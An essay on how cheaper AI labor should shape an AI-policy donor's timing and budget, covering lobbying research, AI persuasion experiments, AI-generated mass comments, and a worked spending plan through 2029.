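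Monitoring is mostly well-defined work. An advocacy group has to follow Congress, 50 state legislatures, several agencies and the companies' own rules. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can research online, draft summaries and fill in forms. A company's description of its own product isn't strong evidence, but a person can check an alert against the text of a bill in a few minutes. The greater risk is that AI fails to flag a clause, since nobody will then look for it. Monitoring, like drafting, is already too cheap for a donor to gain much by waiting.

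Drafting is also less scarce than it seems, because legislators have long used words that other people wrote for them. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, quote a news report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements that more than a dozen lawmakers put on the record in the 2009 House debate on health care. Any competent writer could have produced those statements. Genentech's advantage was having lawmakers who were willing to use them, and AI doesn't give a new group lawmakers who will use its drafts.

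### Letters to officials

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI-written emails could pass for a concerned citizen's. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes. Students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3, then OpenAI's latest model, wrote the other half, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Kreps and Kriner report for Brookings that response rates to the two kinds of email differed by 2% overall, and not at all on three of the issues.

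GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, so writing quality hasn't been much of an obstacle for six years. But a reply is a poor measure of influence, because an office can answer with a standard paragraph and forget the letter. The legislators also didn't know that a machine had written half of the letters.

AI can do nearly all the work of a letter-writing campaign, but the campaign loses much of its value once everyone can run one. Letters from constituents are informative partly because they take effort, which shows that the writer cares. Suppose 100 people care enough about a bill to write to their representative. If a campaign adds 4,900 AI-written letters, the chance that any one letter comes from someone who cares falls to 2%, and the staff would be right to ignore most of them. The first groups to use AI this way may benefit while making everyone's later letters less persuasive.

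### Twenty thousand comments about water heaters

Something like this has already happened to the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California. Its staff spent nearly two years developing rules to shift homes from gas to electric water heaters and furnaces, partly by charging fees on the gas models, according to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026). Canary Media reports that the board rejected the rules 7 to 5 in June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them.

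A Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology republished, traced the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick. Accounts differ on whether AI generated all of the comments or only many. Environmental and health advocates have asked officials to investigate whether the opposition was largely fake.

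The comments may have decided the vote, since one member switching sides would have produced a tie. But opponents also lobbied in ordinary ways. Eight months before the vote, the gas company SoCalGas warned the board in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) that the rules as then written would affect about 10 million appliances. Board members could also see for themselves that homeowners might be angry.

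The case suggests that large numbers of cheap comments are most useful for stopping a policy. The district's staff needed nearly two years to write the rules, while opponents only had to make seven members doubt them. An AI safety group could use the same method against a bad bill, but it couldn't use mass comments to draft a good one or bring it to a vote. The group would also risk its reputation with officials it may need for years. If a regulator finds that letters were sent in supporters' names without their knowledge, it will probably give less weight to the group's next honest letter.

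### Persuading voters

AI performs better at persuasion than at any other task here, at least under test conditions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved ratings almost 12 points more than in a control group. Talking with AI changed minds 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word AI-written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

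In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 text conversations in four experiments. AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. It beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although they had helped choose the issues and had been paid to prepare. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than AI. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21.

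AI seems to have won largely by being fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it no longer outperformed debaters who had trained against it. The result may not apply to spoken conversations, especially meetings where a busy legislator interrupts.

The most effective method also risks making the AI's claims less accurate. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, telling the March version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive but cut the accuracy of its claims from 78% to 62%. A campaign that will never meet these voters again might accept that, but a group that needs a committee's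 trust for ten years couldn't.

The effects last longer than those of the television advertising in Texas, but they still fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A donor should therefore wait until shortly before the vote to fund these conversations, as with television advertising.

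The main difficulty will be getting people to talk to the AI. The conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid to take a survey. If 2% of a state's voters agreed to such a conversation, average opinion in the state would move by only about a quarter of a point (2% of 12.9 points). To match the five points that a heavy week of advertising added to Rick Perry's support in Texas, AI would have to talk to 39% of voters. Even that figure is too low, because people change their view of a policy more easily than their vote. In both papers the researchers doubt that many people would hold such conversations outside a survey. As the cost of arguing falls toward zero, campaigns will spend most of their budgets on finding people who will listen.

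### What lobbyists' clients pay for

AI that knows more than lobbyists may not replace many of them, because clients seem to pay lobbyists partly for their contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by 24% as soon as that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before but had lost a contact in the Senate, so the drop is hard to explain if clients pay only for knowledge, as lobbyists often claim.

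*The Power of K Street*, an article about an earlier version of the research, puts the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist and reports that it lasted at least three years. These lobbyists were experienced and had every reason to replace the lost contact, but they mostly couldn't. A donor who founds an advocacy group in 2029 should expect it to take at least three years to build contacts from nothing.

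Cheap AI would probably not change this finding, because it would replace the lobbyists' knowledge but not their contact with the senator. But the lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue after the senator left. Some of that came from other contacts, and some from research, drafting and monitoring, which AI can increasingly do. The 24% drop is best read as the value of one contact, not as the full share of lobbying that needs humans.

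Bertrand and colleagues examined federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, which named about 37,000 lobbyists. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had donated to his campaign. When a politician moved to a new committee, his connected lobbyists tended to follow him, taking up 17% to 77% more of his new issues than would otherwise be expected, depending on the method. A health care lobbyist might start lobbying on defense, for example, because her contact had changed committees. This would be surprising if clients mainly wanted expertise.

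Clients also paid more for contacts than for expertise. Lobbying firms charged 8% to 10% more when the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more when it included a specialist. When Congress became more active on an issue, the specialists' pay didn't rise, and lobbyists without a specialty started working on it. So even before AI, other people could acquire a specialist's knowledge or do without it fairly easily, and AI should lower the premium for that knowledge further.

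However, Bertrand and colleagues also found that, among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the nonspecialists. Politicians seem more willing to hear from the other side when the person knows the subject. This matters because AI rules need Republican votes to pass before 2029. If every office has an AI system that can explain technical points, Republicans may lose their best reason to meet with a Democratic expert.

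The small premiums strengthen the case for saving. Clients paid at most about a tenth more for a connected team, so most of the fee went on work that an unconnected team would also have done. If much of that was paperwork, AI could do more of a lobbying firm's job than the usual emphasis on contacts suggests. But campaign donations are a crude measure of relationships, and the true premium for a close one may be larger.

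### Who gets a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether a group is more likely to get a meeting when a congressional office knows its members are political donors. In the summer of 2013, a liberal organization, CREDO Action, asked 191 members of the House for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen of its supporters were ready to attend, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. CREDO mentioned the donations to 64 randomly chosen offices and described the supporters to the other 127 only as constituents.

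Similar shares of offices offered some kind of meeting, 48% of those that knew about the donations and 43% of the rest. But the member of Congress or the chief of staff met the group in eight of the 64 offices that knew (12.5%) and in three of the 127 that didn't (2.4%). The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but with only 11 such meetings in total, its exact size is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show whether the meetings achieved anything. Only nine members later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportion in the two groups.

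However, when Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to local governments in five states for *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, they found no sign that the governments treated donors better. The law requires officials to answer those requests, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to see, so the two results are consistent if donations matter mainly where officials have a choice.

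Cheap AI might make campaign donations matter more for getting access to legislators. Legislators have little time and staff, and they favor visitors who offer electoral support or useful information about policy, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying. If AI makes information plentiful, electoral support will be scarcer, and a charity can't legally offer it. A research group that gets meetings today because it is useful may find them harder to get in 2029. That is a reason to fund such groups to build relationships now, while their expertise still gets them meetings.

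### Coalitions, testimony and office

AI can find possible allies for a coalition, compare their public positions and draft the joint letter, but it can't promise a group's support. If a labor union, a group of worried parents and a conservative think tank agree to support the same audit clause, each leader has to persuade her own members and take the blame if it goes wrong. People who can work across party lines are also rare. In Bertrand's data, specialists from the opposing party made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to an average politician, while nonspecialists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

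AI can help prepare testimony, but a person has to deliver it. A committee chair decides whom to invite, and the members want a person who can answer questions and will face consequences for lying. Rehearsing against AI may help less than one would hope. After their defeat, 43 of the elite debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

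Holding office is the task AI is least able to take over, because the law reserves it for people. A member of the U.S. House must be at least 25 and have been a citizen for seven years. AI can brief members, answer their mail and draft their amendments, which may let one legislator do the work that now takes a large staff. But a donor who wants more legislators in office in 2029 who understand AI needs candidates to decide to run by about 2027.

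### What cheap labor leaves scarce

Officials won't have more attention to give when analysis gets cheaper. Suppose a member of Congress has ten half-hour meetings a week for outside groups, or about 500 a year. If 1,000 groups with credible proposals each ask for a meeting, half of them get one. If AI lets 10,000 groups prepare credible proposals, only one in twenty gets a meeting, even if the proposals are better than before.

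Opponents can buy the same labor. Firms like CiviClick will work for whoever pays, and nobody can restrict persuasive AI to the side with the better case. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and trained a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the previous August.

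Even when both sides of a policy dispute have AI, it can help one more than the other. Suppose a bill has 40 important clauses. An industry association with 30 lawyers has studied all of them, and a charity with two has studied eight. If AI lets both sides study all 40, the charity gains a great deal and the association almost nothing. Cheap analysis helps most where one side could never afford enough of it, and that has usually been the side asking for stricter rules. But the two sides would then compete through meetings, advertising and campaign money, where the association is still ahead. The charity can also get much of this benefit from today's AI, so its funder needn't wait for cheaper AI labor.

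The companies that sell the best AI labor are also the ones that AI governance rules would bind. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. A campaign to require licenses for frontier models might get only weak arguments from those models. It could instead run a model on its own machines, but that model would be less capable.

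Cheap AI labor doesn't change the date of an election, and it can't do much to speed up the building of trust. Staff come to rely on an outside expert after several of her warnings have proved right, and each warning takes months or years to test. If experts each make four checkable predictions a year about how companies will respond to new rules, one who is right 80% of the time will often look no better after a year than one who is right 60% of the time. AI could speed this up by making many small predictions that can be checked within days, but staff would still have to decide whether a good record on small questions is evidence of good judgment on large ones.

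### If officials rely on AI too

All three limits depend on officials working much as they do now, which good AI assistants might change. A legislator's assistants could read all 20,000 comments on a rule, group the duplicates, ask the supposed senders whether they wrote them, and pick out the ten arguments nobody had made before. They could also check each side's claims before a meeting. Unknown groups with strong evidence would then be much more likely to be noticed, and well-connected groups with weak evidence less likely. If several offices let their AI systems negotiate with one another overnight, they might agree on a clause in days instead of months.

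A donor who expects this has good reason to save. In 2029 she could pay for excellent public analysis, and officials' assistants would find it without a lobbyist. She would also need less human labor, so its price, *h* in the break-even rule, would matter much less.

Public resistance to AI in this role may not be a large obstacle, at least for routine work. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes two experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch on how constituents react to AI-assisted replies. It concludes that AI can increase trust by making replies more personal and responsive, though answering mail is very different from letting AI decide which clause to accept.

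Better AI assistants would do more to relieve a shortage of reading time than a shortage of political support. In CREDO's experiment, senior people in congressional offices were more willing to meet visitors described as donors, even though the offices learned nothing about the chemical from this. An assistant told to help its employer win reelection would presumably prioritize donors too. Lobbyists would also learn to write for the assistants, as companies now write web pages for search engines.

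AI assistants would save more time on reading than on bargaining, as with rounds of comments on a draft bill, and a technical agency and a divided Senate differ in how much of each they do. An agency might work a good deal faster by 2029, so saving money for cheap AI labor is more reasonable for agency rules than for federal statutes.

The table estimates how much of each task's present cost AI could take over. These estimates are informed guesses, because the experiments measure quality or effect, not cost. Both 2029 columns assume that AI improves quickly, but they differ in whether officials still prefer dealing with people.

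How much work an organization can hand to AI depends heavily on its mix of tasks. If officials still prefer dealing with people in 2029, an institute that spends 80% of its budget on research and 20% on meetings could hand over about 76% of its work, while a lobbying group with the opposite split could hand over about 34%. If that AI work were almost free, a dollar would buy about four times as much from the institute as today, but only one and a half times as much from the lobbying group. If officials rely on AI, a dollar would buy about seven times as much from the institute and two and a half times as much from the lobbying group.

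| Task | AI's share in late 2026 | 2029, if officials prefer people | 2029, if officials rely on AI | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring bills | 80% | 95% | 95% | Decide what deserves a response |
| Writing public comments | 80% | 95% | 95% | Vouch that the comment is genuine |
| Research | 50% | 90% | 95% | Choose the question and check the answer |
| Drafting bills | 50% | 75% | 90% | Settle the disputed clauses |
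| Testifying | 40% | 50% | 60% | Appear and answer questions |
| Persuading voters | 30% | 60% | 60% | Get voters to listen |
| Building coalitions | 10% | 20% | 40% | Commit their organizations |
| Meeting officials | 10% | 20% | 50% | Earn trust and ask for a decision |
| Holding office | 10% | 20% | 40% | Win elections and cast votes |

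## Dividing a budget and knowing when to change it

Once a donor has estimated how much of each task AI can take over, she can apply the break-even rule to a budget. Suppose she has $50 million in her own name, in shares she can sell at any time. In December 2026 she is deciding what to spend over the next two years and what to keep until 2029. Every input is an assumption, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

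### Four things to buy

She assumes that by 2029 her investments will have grown twice as much as other people's spending on the same issues (*R* = 2). She also assumes that AI will do its share of the work 100 times more cheaply (*c* = 100) and that human work will cost twice as much as today (*h* = 2). She should wait if *G*, the value of a saved dollar relative to one spent now, is above 1.

| Purchase | *q* | *s* | *G* | *G* if *h* = 1 | *G* if *R* = 1 | *G* if both are 1 |
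|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and drafts for the 2027 Congress | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A seat on a standards committee | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| General policy research | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 16.5 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Opinion advertising | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

"Staff" means the researchers, lawyers and lobbyists at outside groups who work with Congress. For them, *G* is 2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.005 + 1), or about 0.6, so she should pay for them now. The standards seat is a toss-up. Research can wait in every column. Advertising can usually wait too, assuming there will be an equally important vote in 2028 or 2029.

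The decision on staff depends heavily on what human work will cost. If it costs the same in 2029 as today, *G* rises to 1.2 and she should save the staff money as well.

It also depends on *q*. A value of 0.3 means that the same work for a later Congress would achieve less than a third as much. One reason to believe this is that several drafts are already competing to become the first federal law, including the House bill, Anthropic's text and a Senate draft from September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. A reason to set *q* higher is that President Trump may veto a strong bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes that threat as a chance to pass lighter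 rules. A donor who wants strict rules might conclude that her real chance comes after January 2029. If she raises *q* to 0.5, *G* is 1.0 and she no longer has a reason to hurry.

An *R* of 2 probably favors saving too much. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, which would be a sixfold rise in two years. If all spending in an area grew that fast again, *R* would be 2 only if the donor's shares grew twelvefold by the end of 2028. The figures leave out lobbying and elections, where spending may grow more slowly. Still, she should take the *R* = 1 column seriously. If she considers all four columns equally likely, the average *G* for staff and drafts is 0.67.

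### From ratios to dollars

*G* compares each kind of work with the same kind later, but a saved dollar can go to whatever is most useful in 2029. With the original inputs, a dollar saved for research does as much as $8.60 of research today. If legislative work in 2027 is only five times as valuable per dollar as research is now, she should save the money and buy research later. The advantage of buying research later will shrink as every group gets cheap analysis and officials have no more time to read it than before. The split below assumes that once she has bought all the research she wants in 2029, another dollar of research does no more good than a dollar of legislative work that year.

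She also has to allow for diminishing returns. Suppose the benefit of each extra dollar for the 2027 Congress falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $40 million. With *G* at 0.67, she should stop when the next dollar achieves 67% as much as the first. That happens a third of the way to $40 million, at about $13 million, which would pay for 26 people for two years at $250,000 a year each.

| Use | Amount | When she spends it |
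|---|---|---|
| Contributions to candidates | $0.3 million | 2027–28 |
| Staff and drafts for Congress and the states | $13 million | 2027–28 |
| Experts on standards and codes of practice | $2 million | 2027–29 |
| Reserve for sudden windows | $7 million | Within weeks of an opening |
| Savings | $27.7 million | Fall 2028 for advertising, 2029 for research |

The budget includes money for standards work because a few experts cost little and *s* = 0.6 may be too high for work that is mostly meetings. If AI could do only 30% of it, *G* would fall to 0.57.

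Apart from the reserve and the savings, the plan spends about 31% of the budget. That is near the bottom of the 30–50% that Manifund recommends and about six times MacAskill's 5%. These comparisons give little reason for confidence in the plan, because the 31% depends on the guess of $40 million. If extra money for the 2027 Congress became useless at $15 million, she would spend about $5 million on it, and the early share would drop to 15%.

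Someone with $500,000 faces the same *G* but should divide her money differently. Her giving is too small to lower the value of the next dollar, so if the first dollar for the 2027 Congress is better spent than saved, so is her last. She can give everything to one or two good groups, because other donors will cover what she leaves out. Giving 20 candidates the legal maximum would take 28% of her budget, compared with 0.3% of the larger donor's.

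She needn't worry that good small projects will run out. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the need for early, fast funding that tolerates failure won't end when richer donors arrive, because new projects will keep starting small. It also warns that most such grants achieve little or nothing and that a few big successes make up for the rest. A small donor making two grants may well miss all of those successes, which is a reason to give through a fund if she can't judge the projects herself.

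### What to do first

Allowances that lapse, such as those for contributions to candidates, come first in the budget because no later investment return can replace them. A charity's lobbying limit also resets each year, so a grant that lets it hire a lobbyist in January rather than July uses twelve months of the allowance instead of six. However, an allowance is worth using only if the donor values what the money would buy. She could also give a national party committee the year's maximum before December 31, but she can reasonably choose not to, because the party would spend the money on its own priorities.

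The next priority is people and organizations that grow slowly. Coefficient Giving believes money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. It doesn't say how much more, but it is acting on this belief. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

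Any one of those grants is larger than the donor's whole budget, so she would add little by giving to the same groups. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work and that it expects to keep turning down good proposals, so she could ask which policy proposals it liked but declined. She can also pay for lobbying and campaigns, which most charitable money can't freely fund.

Promising several years of support helps a group hire, since few people leave a good job for one year's funding. The donor doesn't have to pay it all at once. If she commits $6 million over three years and pays $2 million at the start of each year, the other $4 million can keep earning returns during the first year. She should hold the next year's payment in cash so that a fall in the market doesn't lead to layoffs.

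Third, she sets up the reserve before deciding how to invest the rest. If she leaves the reserve until last, all her money will probably be in shares when she needs it.

### A reserve she can spend in weeks

Cook and Corlouer offer some support for holding money back. Their model can include a "fire alarm", a clear warning that AGI is close. Funders who spend 10% of their money in the six months after an alarm do 36% better than with no alarm. If they have a year's warning and spend 20%, they do 56% better. A reserve of $7 million is 14% of this donor's budget, which is between those two percentages. However, part of the gain comes from knowing when AGI will arrive, and a real donor may never be that sure. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so holding a reserve doesn't justify doing less now.

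The reserve should be in cash or short-term government bonds. AI shares are a poor choice because the events that make regulation more likely can also make them fall. Smith notes that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, just as the prospects for a federal law improved. A donor who kept her reserve in those shares would have had less to spend when she most wanted to spend it.

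She should hold the money in two accounts. About $4 million could go into a donor-advised fund for research and public education. If she gives the fund shares that have risen in value, she owes no capital gains tax on them, and the fund can sell them and hold cash. The other $3 million should stay in her own name, because a donor-advised fund can't pay for campaigns. She will owe tax when she sells the shares she keeps, so she should sell them now rather than during a crisis.

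Most of the delay in giving comes from approvals and paperwork, which she can deal with in advance. She could choose about ten groups, check their accounts and legal status, and agree on a standard contract that leaves only the amount and purpose blank. One trusted person could then approve grants of up to $250,000 alone, and larger ones would need a second signature.

Existing funders show that this is realistic. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* promises decisions in about five days on requests of up to $20,000, and has awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 grants, or about $3,200 each. Large grants needn't take much longer. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Coefficient chose this example to show how fast it can be, but it also says it changed its process so that a typical grant needs only one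 person's approval besides the investigator's. *Find funding fast* describes how the researcher Leo Gao asked a friend for help with a program of very small grants and launched it the same day.

A donor without staff can join a pooled fund. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes one that has raised over $30 million, committed to more than 150 grants, and aims to move quickly on new opportunities, including in governance. The donor doesn't choose the projects, and because the fund is charitable, it can't replace the $3 million in her own name.

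If sudden windows open about once a year and she spends a third of the reserve on each, the money covers three windows. There is about a 35% chance that more than three open in three years, and a 5% chance that none do. She should therefore refill the reserve from savings whenever it falls below half.

### How the plan goes wrong

The most likely mistake in the first year is believing in a deadline that isn't real. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.2 million, two of them for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. It says the EU's AI Office needed these tests before gaining powers to enforce rules on frontier AI on August 2. The date was real, but the office would still need tests after it, so late work would have been less useful but far from worthless. A third grant, to the Centre for Long-Term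 Resilience, was meant to defend Britain's AI safety institutions during a "narrow window", but no date or event marks the end of that window. The sign of false urgency is a deadline that passes without the predicted loss, followed by a request for the same project with a new date. The donor should write down each deadline a group gives her and check the list before renewing its grant.

She may also pay for things that would have happened anyway. Her grantees have no reason to tell her this and may not know, but she can learn something from the proposals she rejects. If most of them went ahead a year later at about the same size with other funding, the ones she funded would probably have gone ahead without her too. She should then move toward work that other donors can't or won't fund.

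It is harder to tell whether her spending has provoked opponents, because industry groups spend money for many reasons. She should look for a change soon after her spending becomes public, such as Republican cosponsors withdrawing from a bill or new advertising against its sponsors. Advertisements that name her or her grantees would be clearer evidence. If that happens, she should stop the public campaign and keep paying for drafting and meetings, which attract less attention.

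A donor can also keep saving indefinitely. In Asterisk's discussion, Reich points out that the sponsor of a donor-advised fund earns fees on the money it holds, so it has an incentive to keep the money invested. The donor's reasons to wait will also sound sensible every year, because she can always expect AI to get cheaper soon. Signs of indefinite saving are that she has postponed the same spending twice, or that her standard for a good project rises along with her portfolio. One protection is a written instruction that any savings left on December 31, 2029 go to funds she has already named, unless she and someone outside her family both sign a postponement.

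### Dates for a second look

New evidence should change only what she does with uncommitted money, because groups can't plan if she cuts their grants every time a forecast moves. To avoid reacting to noise, she could shift money only when a new input moves *G* to the other side of 1 and at least 30% beyond it.

She should first check on Congress at the end of June 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes pending bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches, and by then it should be clear which ones the leadership is taking seriously. If Congress has passed a law overriding state rules on AI development, she should move money from new state campaigns on that subject to work on how the responsible agency carries out the law, and keep some for any fight over renewal. If President Trump has vetoed a strong bill and Congress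 lacks the votes to override him, work aimed at 2029 looks better. Raising *q* to 0.8 lifts *G* for staff and drafts to 1.6, and she should make no new grants for them beyond what keeps good teams together. She should check again in December 2027, when supporters of preemption may try to attach it to the annual defense bill.

Also in mid-2027, she should find out what new donors are funding. Companies often bar insiders from selling shares for up to six months after a listing, and at Anthropic that restriction would last until about May. Once the new donors start giving, she should leave the work they fund well to them and look for work they have missed. For example, if donations to policy research triple but nobody is paying for lobbying, she should cut her planned research spending and keep more for lobbying.

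Every six months, starting in June 2027, she should test whether AI can match policy staff. She could take ten recent assignments from groups she funds, have AI do the same work, and ask an experienced former congressional aide to judge both versions without knowing which is which. Once the aide would send the AI's version to a legislator as often as the human one, she should start spending the money she saved for cheap AI research, even if that happens in 2027, and stop paying for analysts whose main job is writing reports.

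Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are worth checking at the same time. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates that a funder who went from near certainty of a later arrival to near certainty of an early one would do 40% better by changing her spending to match than by keeping her old plan. For a change in the opposite direction, the gain is 20%. The inputs are Cook's own guesses from 2022, and a forecast that moves by a few months is a much smaller change than either of these. Still, the gap between the two gains suggests watching more closely for signs that powerful AI is coming sooner than for signs that it is coming later. If it is likely to arrive before 2029, funders would need to spend savings earmarked for that year earlier.

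The last check before she is due to spend the savings is in September 2028. By then she should know which races and ballot measures are close enough for advertising to matter, and she can sell the shares to pay for the ads. She should also have drafts and people ready for the next administration before election day.
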